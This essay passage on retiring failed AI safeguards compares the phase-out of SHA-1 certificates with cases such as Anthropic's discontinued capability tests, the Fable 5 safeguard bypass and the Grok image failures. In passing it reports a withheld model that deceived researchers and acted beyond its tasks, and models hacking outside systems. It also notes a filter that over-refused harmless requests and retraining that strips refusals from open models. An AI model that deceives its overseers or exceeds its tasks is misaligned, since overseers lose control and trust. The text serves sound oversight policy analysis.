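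Some subordinate authorities also still had SHA-1 certificates from before the ban. The Chrome Root Program's *moving forward together* cites the ban on new SHA-1 certificates as an example of a rule that stops new uses of an old practice, and notes that such rules can leave "significant gaps". According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 66 Meeting in Warsaw, Poland*, Google listed SHA-1 in October 2025 among practices that no longer made sense. Corey Bonnell of DigiCert said the remaining allowances should be removed, and Ben Wilson pointed out that Mozilla's policy already banned SHA-1.

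Google's Ryan Dickson and Chris Clements turned this into a ballot. It required authorities to revoke all unexpired SHA-1 certificates of subordinate authorities by 15 September 2026, and to stop using SHA-1 in new lists of revoked certificates from that date. The CA/Browser Forum's *2026-01-15 Minutes of the Server Certificate Working Group* (2026) record that Dickson had received no feedback on the mailing list, and nobody on the call objected. Twenty-six authorities and four browser makers voted in favour and none voted against, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC097* (2026). SECOM, which in 2014 was the only member to oppose the ban on new SHA-1 certificates, voted yes.

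The ballot gives "cyber hygiene" as its first benefit. That is about right for the old subordinate certificates, because a forger would need a second preimage to exploit one, unless somebody had prepared it as half of a collision before 2016. The lists of revoked certificates were a slightly greater risk, because authorities were still signing new ones with SHA-1. But the authorities write these lists themselves, so an outsider would have had great difficulty getting collision data into one.

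In March, Zacharopoulos (2026) noted in *Revocation of SHA-1 subCAs* that the summary of deadlines in the Baseline Requirements did not make the duty to revoke clear. Someone reading only the summary could have concluded that it was enough to stop using SHA-1. He proposed a more explicit entry, and Martijn Katerbarg of Sectigo suggested keeping both entries. In May, the CA/Browser Forum extended the duty to subordinate authorities that issue email certificates, as its release notes show.

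It is unclear whether every authority met the September deadline. Auditors examine authorities only once a year, so many of the first audits to cover that date will not appear until 2027. A missed revocation would matter little to people with modern browsers, which already reject a chain that contains a SHA-1 certificate from a subordinate authority.

Scientific computing has a later timetable than the web. WLCG (2025), the international computing network for CERN's particle collider, proposed in November to stop supporting SHA-1 at the end of 2026. That would give the affected certificate authorities a full year to set up replacements. Changing the hash function on a list of revoked certificates was much easier than replacing an authority, and one authority had recently done it in a day.

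## Has a failed AI safeguard or safety test ever been retired, and by whom?

AI companies have withdrawn safeguards that failed, but in most documented cases each company acted alone and only on its own products. A safeguard here is a measure or test that people rely on to keep an AI system's use or behaviour safe. SHA-1 was the same function in every certificate that used it, so a ban on it meant the same thing to everybody. AI safeguards vary from company to company, and it is often harder to tell when one has failed.

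### OpenAI's text classifier

On 31 January 2023 OpenAI released a free tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. OpenAI hoped such tools would help against automated disinformation, academic cheating and chatbots posing as people. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the tool labelled 26% of the AI-written texts as likely AI-written and wrongly gave 9% of the human-written texts the same label.

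If a teacher ran the classifier on 100 essays, 20 written by AI and 80 by students, and got the same error rates, it would flag about five of the AI-written essays and about seven of the others. Most of the flagged students would be innocent. The flags would be right more often than wrong only if AI had written more than about a quarter of the essays. OpenAI did warn people not to base decisions mainly on the classifier.

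OpenAI had therefore published the evidence against its classifier on the day of its release. It withdrew the tool on 20 July because of its "low rate of accuracy", apparently without advance notice. OpenAI said it was researching better ways to trace where a text came from, but it offered no replacement.

After OpenAI withdrew its detector, schools and universities could still use others. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reported that universities had widely adopted such tools. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism checks, said its detector had checked 65 million essays in three months. If students had written all of those essays themselves, each percentage point in the false positive rate would have meant 650,000 wrongly flagged essays. Although OpenAI's figures didn't show that Turnitin's detector was equally bad, OpenAI's withdrawal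 didn't oblige anyone to show that Turnitin's was better.

An outside enforcer did act against another detector in April 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, accused Workado of advertising its detector as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. A coin toss would be right about 50% of the time. According to the complaint, Workado had trained or tuned its model to classify only academic writing, although the company claimed to have used blog posts and Wikipedia entries too.

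The FTC approved a final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Under the order, Workado must have reliable evidence for any claim about a detector's effectiveness, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance for several years. Workado can still sell the detector, and its customers can still use it. The order is closer to Chrome's warnings about SHA-1 certificates than to Chrome's eventual block of them, except that no block is due to follow. It binds only Workado, though other sellers may take it as a warning.

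### Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests each new model for abilities that could cause great harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for these abilities. Many of the tests are "rule-out" tests, in which a low score is evidence that the model is safely below a threshold. A high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic then needs other evidence that it hasn't.

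In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger protections if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic had not determined whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, met that condition, so it released the model with the stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls it the first release under that standard. The protections included automated filters that blocked help with weapons and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

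This was a good rule for when a test stops producing a clear result. Mozilla's old policy accepted SHA-1 until somebody had a practical attack, whereas Anthropic had to add protection while the danger was still uncertain. But Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the tests and made the decision itself. It also said it might remove the protections if it later concluded Opus 4 was below the threshold.

By February 2026, several of the tests had stopped being informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and safety of Claude Opus 4.6, discusses whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". In one test, the model had to make code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup with the standard tools and a 427-fold speedup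 with experimental ones. It passed the thresholds on most tasks in that group of tests. On a second group it scored 0.6124, where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out.

Anthropic concluded that the first group was "no longer useful as rule-out evidence" and discontinued it. It then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. Anthropic asked them whether three months of improvements to the model's tools would probably let it replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

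Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes. It reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final count as none out of 16. Anthropic had reason to follow up, since several of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. But the system card mentions no similar check on the other eleven, so the process could correct a mistaken yes but not a mistaken no. The respondents also worked for the company whose obligations depended on the result. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the independent evaluator METR, also notes that Anthropic relied mainly on this survey because most of the tests had become too easy for its models.

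A wrong answer would have mattered less than it might seem, because crossing the threshold would have required a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had and a report on the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic prepared such a report anyway. Preparing it was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, and much better than relying on the survey alone.

Anthropic also changed the threshold in a biology trial, where reviewers counted the critical errors in procedures that experts had written with the model's help. It had previously treated an average of fewer than 4.5 errors out of 18 as an important warning sign. It lowered this to 1.8, which made the warning about its own model harder to trigger, and explained that the new figure better reflected the practical difficulties. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the model would have passed under either threshold.

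Later documents suggest Anthropic came to rely less on fixed thresholds. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for the company's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a new version of the policy that puts more weight on overall assessments of risk. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that a version of the model without the usual safety training scored in the range of a threshold for harmful manipulation, but noted that the test appeared saturated, meaning models already scored near its maximum. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he expects developers to modify a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

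That may often be the right decision, because a bad test should not force a company to act on a false alarm. But a developer that can retire a test just as its model reaches the threshold needs to give outsiders good evidence that the test is at fault. Anthropic published its scores and explained its doubts, so outsiders could at least criticise the decision. It gave no advance notice, and other developers did not have to change anything.

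### A coding benchmark

OpenAI's retirement of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 came closer to a public campaign. This benchmark, a standard set of 500 programming problems for comparing models, measures ability, not safety. The problems come from public software projects. A model gets a description of each problem and writes a fix, which counts as correct only if it passes tests the model has not seen.

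OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description did not mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

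That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already scored 81%. But some models had seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of the original fixes from memory.

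OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, recommended that other developers do the same, and suggested using SWE-bench Pro until OpenAI had built better benchmarks. Rivals might have questioned its motives because its model was slightly behind Anthropic's on the old benchmark, but its evidence was detailed and covered the faults of its own models too.

Others could ignore the advice. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists it. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, another part of the unofficial summary, Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench results for Claude Mythos Preview after filtering out problems the model might have memorised. The filtering was a reasonable attempt to repair the benchmark because it addressed memorisation, but it did not fix the flawed tests.

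The benchmark also had some use in safety work. OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. Anthropic used 45 of the hardest problems as a checkpoint for a model's ability to work independently. In February, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of them, just under the threshold of 22.5.

When the benchmark is used as a checkpoint, its two faults have opposite effects. Memorised answers raise a model's score and could cause a false alarm. Tests that reject correct answers lower the score, so a model could be more capable than it appears. If even two or three of the 45 problems had such tests, Opus 4.6's true ability might have been above the threshold. That would have made little difference in this case, because Anthropic had already adopted the protections associated with the checkpoint.

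### The order against Claude Fable 5

The US government intervened far more forcefully in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers reported a way around them, and the government learned of the report. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

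The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic believed the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, which its filters blocked as a precaution. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, and the government may have feared that the same weakness would expose more dangerous abilities. But if the danger lay in the abilities described in Amazon's report, the order left them available in other models.

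Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also refused more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity. The government could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

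The government made Anthropic stop offering a model whose safeguard had failed, but Anthropic repaired the safeguard and returned it to use, and no other company had to examine its own safeguards. Anthropic argued that people could get round every safeguard in the industry to some degree, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. If so, banning every imperfect safeguard would be impractical, and a workable rule would have to specify how serious a failure must be before the rule applies.

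### No shared date

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 also found that published defences, and a screen meant to keep harmful material out of training data, failed under determined testing. Such findings do not oblige anyone to stop relying on a defence, just as NIST's 2005 advice did not oblige certificate authorities to give up SHA-1.

| Case | Who showed the failure | Who decided | Notice | Replacement | What people could still use |
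|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Apparently none | None | Other detectors |
| Workado's accuracy claims, 2025 | Independent testing | FTC | April to August | Claims with evidence | The same detector |
| Research-ability tests, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | None | Mainly a staff survey | Similar tests elsewhere |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, for itself | None | SWE-bench Pro | The same benchmark |
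| Fable 5's safeguards, 2026 | Amazon researchers | US government | None | A new filter | Other companies' models |

None of these cases had a date that applied to the whole industry. The FTC and the US government were outside enforcers, but each acted against only one company. OpenAI addressed the whole industry about SWE-bench Verified, but it could only make a recommendation.

After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score each bypass on how much ability it gave an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helped with, how easy it was to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic promised to start deploying fixes at once in the most severe cases. A common score would make it easier to agree that a safeguard had failed, but the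 draft set no deadline for other developers to stop relying on that safeguard.

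## Which AI gatekeepers could set and enforce a retirement date?

No company or government can yet retire a failed AI safeguard the way browser makers retired SHA-1, by setting a date and then making the old method stop working for almost everyone. The European Commission and the largest cloud companies come closest. After an AI retirement date, nobody could keep relying on a particular safeguard, such as a filter inside a product or a test that developers cite as evidence of safety.

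### Five tests drawn from SHA-1

Five conditions made the SHA-1 deadline enforceable, and they can serve as tests of a choke point elsewhere:

1. There are few gatekeepers. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla could settle the dates among themselves.
2. They can detect the old method automatically. Every certificate names its hash function, so a browser could recognise SHA-1 on each visit without asking anybody.
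3. They can refuse it. Few sites could afford to fail in a major browser.
4. A replacement is ready. SHA-256 had been a standard for more than a decade, and every current browser could read it.
5. Evasion costs more than compliance. WoSign lost its place in the browsers over about 60 backdated certificates.

Even SHA-1 did not pass perfectly, since many payment terminals could not use SHA-256.

The tests generalise from a single case, and the ratings that follow are judgements, not findings from the literature. Writers on AI have mostly made other comparisons. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) compares the systems that AI agents will need with HTTPS, but the comparison is about tasks such as identifying agents, not withdrawing a failed safeguard. Anthropic compares its outside evaluators to bank examiners.

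### Developers

A developer can withdraw its own model whenever it likes. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI gave up a planned October launch of a model it expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

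This kind of restraint does more good in AI than it did among certificate authorities. A developer that holds back a deceptive model prevents any harm that model would have done, whereas an authority that gave up SHA-1 alone did not make the web safer, because a forger could go to another one. But one developer's restraint does not prevent deliberate misuse, because somebody who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model with weak filters. OpenAI's decision did not oblige any other developer to look for the same faults.

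Relying on a company to act on its own tests is also risky. The day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

### The search for a common measure

OpenAI argues that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. On 30 November, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people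 AI can get*, noted that the post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A limit on ability is not a retirement date for a safeguard. It needs some of the same things, though, and the first is a measure that competing companies will accept. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ words:

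$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Suppose a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. Its perplexity over the two words is $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$, equivalent on average to choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

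OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for perplexity as a measure of intelligence and published the company's own scores. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied a few days later, on 4 December, by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

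The first is that loss measures only the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for good results on tasks such as coding. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

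Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could, at almost no cost, adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less able. Certificate authorities could not disguise a SHA-1 signature in a similar way. If one had labelled it as SHA-256, the browser would have computed a different fingerprint and rejected the certificate.

His third is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

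Some evidence from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suggests how much a limit would miss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated that models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast on an ability index as the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. A limit might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, and Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to the leading companies' closed models.

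Kaplan's objections are strong, and the second is the most serious for enforcement. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise wants more attention to monitoring and to AI's share of the research. All of these are closer to what people worry about, but two companies would find it harder to measure them the same way.

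A retirement date might be easier to agree on than a limit on ability. Developers would need only a test of whether one safeguard had failed, such as the share of known bypasses that still work, rather than a single measure of intelligence.

### A forum without root programs

The leading American companies already have a place to discuss such a test. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent evaluator to check it again, and have a board committee make sure problems get fixed. The signatories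 also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. According to Basu, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start".

The CA/Browser Forum had no regulatory powers either, but browser makers enforced its rules. The accord has no equivalent enforcer. The four layers don't give Nvidia that role, even though most developers depend on its chips, because they concern companies' control of their own models, not whom Nvidia may supply. Nvidia would also be a poor enforcer of a retirement date, since chips it has already sold will run a model whatever safeguards the model has, if any.

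### Outside evaluators

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access. Their agreements with the evaluators set what the evaluators can see and publish. Neither company has said that an evaluator can block a release.

Anthropic made the stronger offer. It gave six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk staff, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, such as customer data or details of how a model is built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company couldn't publish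 everything relevant to safety and wanted evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does.

METR can therefore announce that a safeguard has failed, but Anthropic decides whether to stop using it. A month earlier, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it, and that METR was too small and too close socially to the people it evaluated. METR's right to publish freely answers part of this criticism. Comparing METR to a bank examiner still overstates its power, because an examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business.

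OpenAI's agreements are narrower. On 16 November it announced pilots with four organisations, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans another test of the company's monitoring.
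- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The Transluce pilot is the most relevant to retiring a failed test. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks studying how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score). If a test misses these, Transluce could provide evidence of the failure, as cryptographers did for SHA-1.

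Apollo Research has a team of six and four months for its pilot evaluation inside OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under these terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can withhold a confirmation but can't hide that it has done so.

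Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but thought they fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By early December, Apollo was objecting too. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Other researchers feared that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Whoever is right about the agreement, a developer that controls access can limit what an evaluator can prove.

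AI evaluators can be useful without a veto. The auditors of certificate authorities could not remove an authority from a browser either, but their reports mattered because root programs required them and could act on them. AI evaluators similarly need to report to a body that can require and act on their reports, and that is independent of the developer. Under the accord, the reports go instead to a committee of the developer's own board.

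### Cloud platforms

Amazon, Microsoft and Google could act as gatekeepers. Synergy Research Group estimates that together they supply about three-fifths of the world's rented cloud infrastructure. Each also sells access to other companies' models as well as its own. Any of them could adopt a rule like a root program's and announce a date after which it would stop offering models that relied on a particular failed filter.

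A cloud company would find it harder to detect a retired filter than a browser did to detect a SHA-1 certificate, because neither the customer's request nor the answer names the filter that checked it. But the company could try known bypasses on each model every night. A filter that stopped 99% of 1,000 attempts would still let ten through, so the rule would need to set a maximum success rate. Developers could also train a filter on the known attempts without fixing the underlying weakness, so the company would have to keep some attempts secret and replace them regularly.

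A large platform could also help with a replacement. The large platforms already sell general-purpose content filters, which a customer can put in front of a model from any supplier. These might be good enough for some uses, though a general filter will probably be worse than a specialized one at spotting, for example, dangerous biology questions.

The main obstacle is commercial. Cloud companies earn money each time someone uses a model, whereas a browser maker earned nothing from a site's SHA-1 certificate. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. Google ran a certificate authority while it was punishing others, so conflicts of interest do not always prevent enforcement. But when Amazon's researchers found the way round Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, the US government, not Amazon, stopped the model. A developer that disliked a platform's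 rule could also keep selling directly from its own website, and some of the largest developers have their own data centres.

### Model-hosting sites

Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers publish open-weight models for download, can remove a model within minutes but are much less able to stop it from circulating. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models made to depict real people after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users had moved thousands of these models to Hugging Face.

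Payment companies managed to change one site's rules, but users got round the change by uploading the same files elsewhere. Large sites could coordinate and automatically recognise exact copies by comparing hashes. But a user can change a file's hash by altering a single parameter, and the model will work as before.

### App stores and Grok

Apple and Google have greater control over phones. Their stores supply most smartphone apps outside China, and the companies can remove an app at any time. In January 2026, politicians and campaigners asked them to use this power because an AI safeguard had failed.

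Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, available in its own app and on Musk's social network, X. Around the new year, X users were asking it to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until the problem was fixed. They argued that the pictures broke the stores' rules, and that both companies had recently been quick to remove apps that let people report sightings of immigration officers.

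At about the same time, X restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people there to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Journalists still got such pictures from Grok afterwards. Both apps stayed in both stores.

Apple's and Google's app stores passed the first test and had the power to refuse, but they could refuse only whole apps. A browser could reject one SHA-1 certificate and still accept another from the same authority. To reject Grok's image filter, Apple and Google would have had to remove either the Grok app, including its harmless uses, or the X app, which would have cut many people off from a large social network.

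Violations were also hard to detect. App reviewers examine an app before it goes into the store, but Grok's filter runs on xAI's servers, so xAI can change it at any time without submitting an update. A ban would also have been easy to get around, because users could open Grok's website in their phone's browser.

Any pressure that Apple or Google put on xAI at the time was private, and other developers got no standard to meet and no deadline. Both companies did act against smaller targets. When the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of apps in their app stores that could digitally undress people, Apple and Google removed some of the apps within days.

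Indonesia and Malaysia acted more quickly against Grok itself, blocking it on 10 and 11 January. Both restored access within weeks, after X gave assurances about its safeguards. As with the US order against Fable 5, governments could stop a service immediately, but each action covered only one service and lasted only until its owner had promised or made a fix.

### Governments

The European Commission has the strongest standing power to act more generally. Under the EU's AI Act, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model, ask for better safeguards, and restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

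The Act requires developers to evaluate these models with methods "reflecting the state of the art". A test that researchers have discredited presumably no longer qualifies, but the Act does not specify when it stops qualifying or who decides. The CA/Browser Forum's first rule on SHA-1, which did not define a "substantial portion" of users, had the same defect.

The Act's code of practice would be a natural place to set a retirement date. Experts wrote the code in 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the code, developers are asked to describe how they assess and limit severe risks, but they largely choose their own tests. A revised version could name a discredited test and a date after which no signatory should cite it. Officials could easily check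 this by looking for the test in each developer's report. Developers outside the code would still have to satisfy the Act in some other way.

A ban on a retired filter would be harder to enforce. The Commission sees no traffic between users and models, so it would have to rely on tests, complaints and documents. Its power also ends at the EU's borders. A developer could use the better safeguard only for European customers, or not sell in the EU, though most would be reluctant to give up such a large market.

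California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is weaker on this point. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives the state no power to withdraw a model. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement could expose a company that drops a test just as its model starts to fail it, at least if the framework mentions the test.

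### Public buyers and insurers

Governments can also set conditions for what they buy. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

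A rule of this kind could affect far more than the government's own computers, because many companies want federal contracts. But the chairs' proposal would identify models by their country of origin, which doesn't indicate whether a particular safeguard works. A buyer interested in safeguards could instead require suppliers to certify that they don't rely on a named test or filter after a certain date. A false statement in a federal contract can be very expensive, so suppliers would have some reason to comply even if violations weren't detected automatically. Companies that did no government work could ignore the rule.

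Insurers could refuse to cover losses from a system that relied on a discredited safeguard, or charge more to cover them. The clearest development so far came in January 2026, when Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude losses from generative AI altogether. An insurer that uses these clauses has no reason to distinguish good safeguards from bad ones. Insurance might become useful once companies have to buy specific cover for AI, but an insurer would normally discover a company's false answer about its safeguards only after a claim.

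### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Few gatekeepers | Automatic detection | Power to refuse | Ready replacement | Costly evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser makers, for SHA-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| AI developers | Yes | Partly | Own models only | Partly | No |
| Outside evaluators | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cloud platforms | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
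| Model-hosting sites | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| App stores | Yes | No | Whole apps only | Partly | No |
| European Commission | Yes | No | Within the EU | No | Partly |
| California | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Public buyers | Partly | No | Own purchases only | Partly | Partly |
| Insurers | Partly | No | Cover only | No | No |

The entries in the replacement column depend partly on the safeguard. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 in less than three weeks, but when its tests of research ability stopped being informative, it had little to replace them with except a staff survey.

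These organisations could make up for some of one another's weaknesses. The Commission could set the date, a cloud platform could run the checks, and METR or Transluce could provide evidence that the safeguard had failed. On the web, Google and Mozilla could each detect a SHA-1 certificate, decide what to do about it and refuse it within its own browser. Splitting these tasks among several organisations would be slower and would give a developer more chances to object.

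### Open-weight models

The easiest way to avoid a retirement date is to use an open-weight model. Many safeguards on a hosted model run on the developer's servers, where users can't change them. Someone who downloads a model can run it without those safeguards and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't update or recall the downloaded copies.

Browser makers could tolerate SHA-1 under withdrawn and private roots because a forgery there endangered only the devices that trusted those roots. But malware written with an open-weight model can harm people who have never used the model, so an exemption for private use would leave much of the danger in place.

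A deadline for hosted models could send more people to open ones. The stricter filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 also blocked harmless requests more often, which gives a programmer who is repeatedly blocked a reason to download an open model instead.

A deadline could still help. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a safeguard on the newest models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The largest open models also need expensive specialised chips, and many businesses run them on rented servers. A cloud company could require those customers to use an approved filter, but it would have to inspect what they were running, and many would object. It could not impose the filter on people who run models on their own hardware.

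### Few companies, but no check at the point of use

The small number of companies is the best reason for optimism. Five developers signed the White House accord, and three companies dominate the cloud market. The web, by contrast, had dozens of certificate authorities, and a forger needed to exploit only one of them.

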